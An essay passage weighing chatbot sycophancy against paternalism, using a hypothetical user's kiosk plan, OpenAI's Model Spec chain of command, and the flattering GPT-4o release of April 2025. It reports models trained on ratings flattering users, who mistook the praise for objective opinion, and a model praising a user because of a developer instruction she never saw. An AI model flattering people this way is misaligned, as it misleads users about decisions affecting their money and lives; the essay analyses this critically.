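A company that publishes such rules can hardly claim that its model only reflects its users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account of each party's role. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers who build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits that OpenAI and the developers set.

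The 2025 version sets out this order in detail, and Mowshowitz finds it essentially unchanged in the new version. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about those instructions or share the developer's goals. If the developer of a business-coaching app told the model to stay upbeat, Nadia might get praise because of an instruction she never saw.

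OpenAI could reply that its rules exist to make the model more faithful to users, much as a lens has to be ground before anyone can see through it. That is a reasonable description of the aim, but OpenAI would then be accepting that the design is its own and claiming that the design is good, which people can test against the model's behaviour.

A rulebook is also different from the objective a model is trained on. OpenAI says that the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants, not how it produces that behaviour, and that training can accidentally teach something else. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An outsider would need to know the reward signals and their weights to find out what a model is optimized for, and the Spec doesn't include them.

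### The charge of paternalism

There are serious reasons to keep a system close to what people ask for. Nadia is an adult, it's her money, and she knows things about her life that a chatbot has no access to. She may have family money to fall back on, or a terminal illness. Someone who overrides her request for her own good is being paternalistic, even if they are right about the kiosk.

The argument about power may be even stronger, because an opinionated friend influences a few people, whereas a chatbot's default reaches hundreds of millions. OpenAI applies this argument to itself, writing that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. It therefore prefers setting defaults that users can change rather than fixed rules. An operator that claims to know what people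 really want can also use that claim to justify whatever suits its business. Nadia can see whether the chatbot followed her instruction, but neither she nor a regulator can easily check a private forecast of what she would want after reflection.

Critics of approval training can accept most of this and still object to the flattery. A chatbot trained on ratings has already departed from what people ask for, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook its flattery for an objective opinion. Some departures are also much more paternalistic than others. Mentioning the rent gives Nadia a fact and leaves the decision to her, whereas refusing to help with the kiosk, hiding its strengths or exaggerating the danger would take away some of her control over it.

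An operator has power whichever target it picks, because somebody must decide how the chatbot answers people who haven't said what they want. Operators can limit that power by publishing the default and letting users change it. But Compass's comparison group hardly used their controls, so a right to change the default may do little for people who never use it.

Part of this disagreement is about values. No experiment can establish whether Nadia's wish for praise today should outweigh what she will want next year, when she owes rent, or whether people are entitled to flattery if they knowingly choose it. Carroll and colleagues' table mostly lists what follows from different answers to the first question.

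Other parts depend on facts that researchers could collect. They could take people who ask only for praise of a plan, randomly give some of them the strengths alone and others the strengths with the main problem, and record what each group does with its money. Asking everyone a year later whether they were glad of the reply would not be enough, because that is the final-reward target again, and people might rate a chatbot highly even if it had talked them into a bad idea. The researchers would also need to ask people before they saw a reply, and to ask similar people who never saw one.

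The warning would be hard to call paternalistic if nearly everyone in all of these groups wanted it. But if a third did not, the operator would still have to decide how many unwanted warnings to accept to keep one kiosk from opening.
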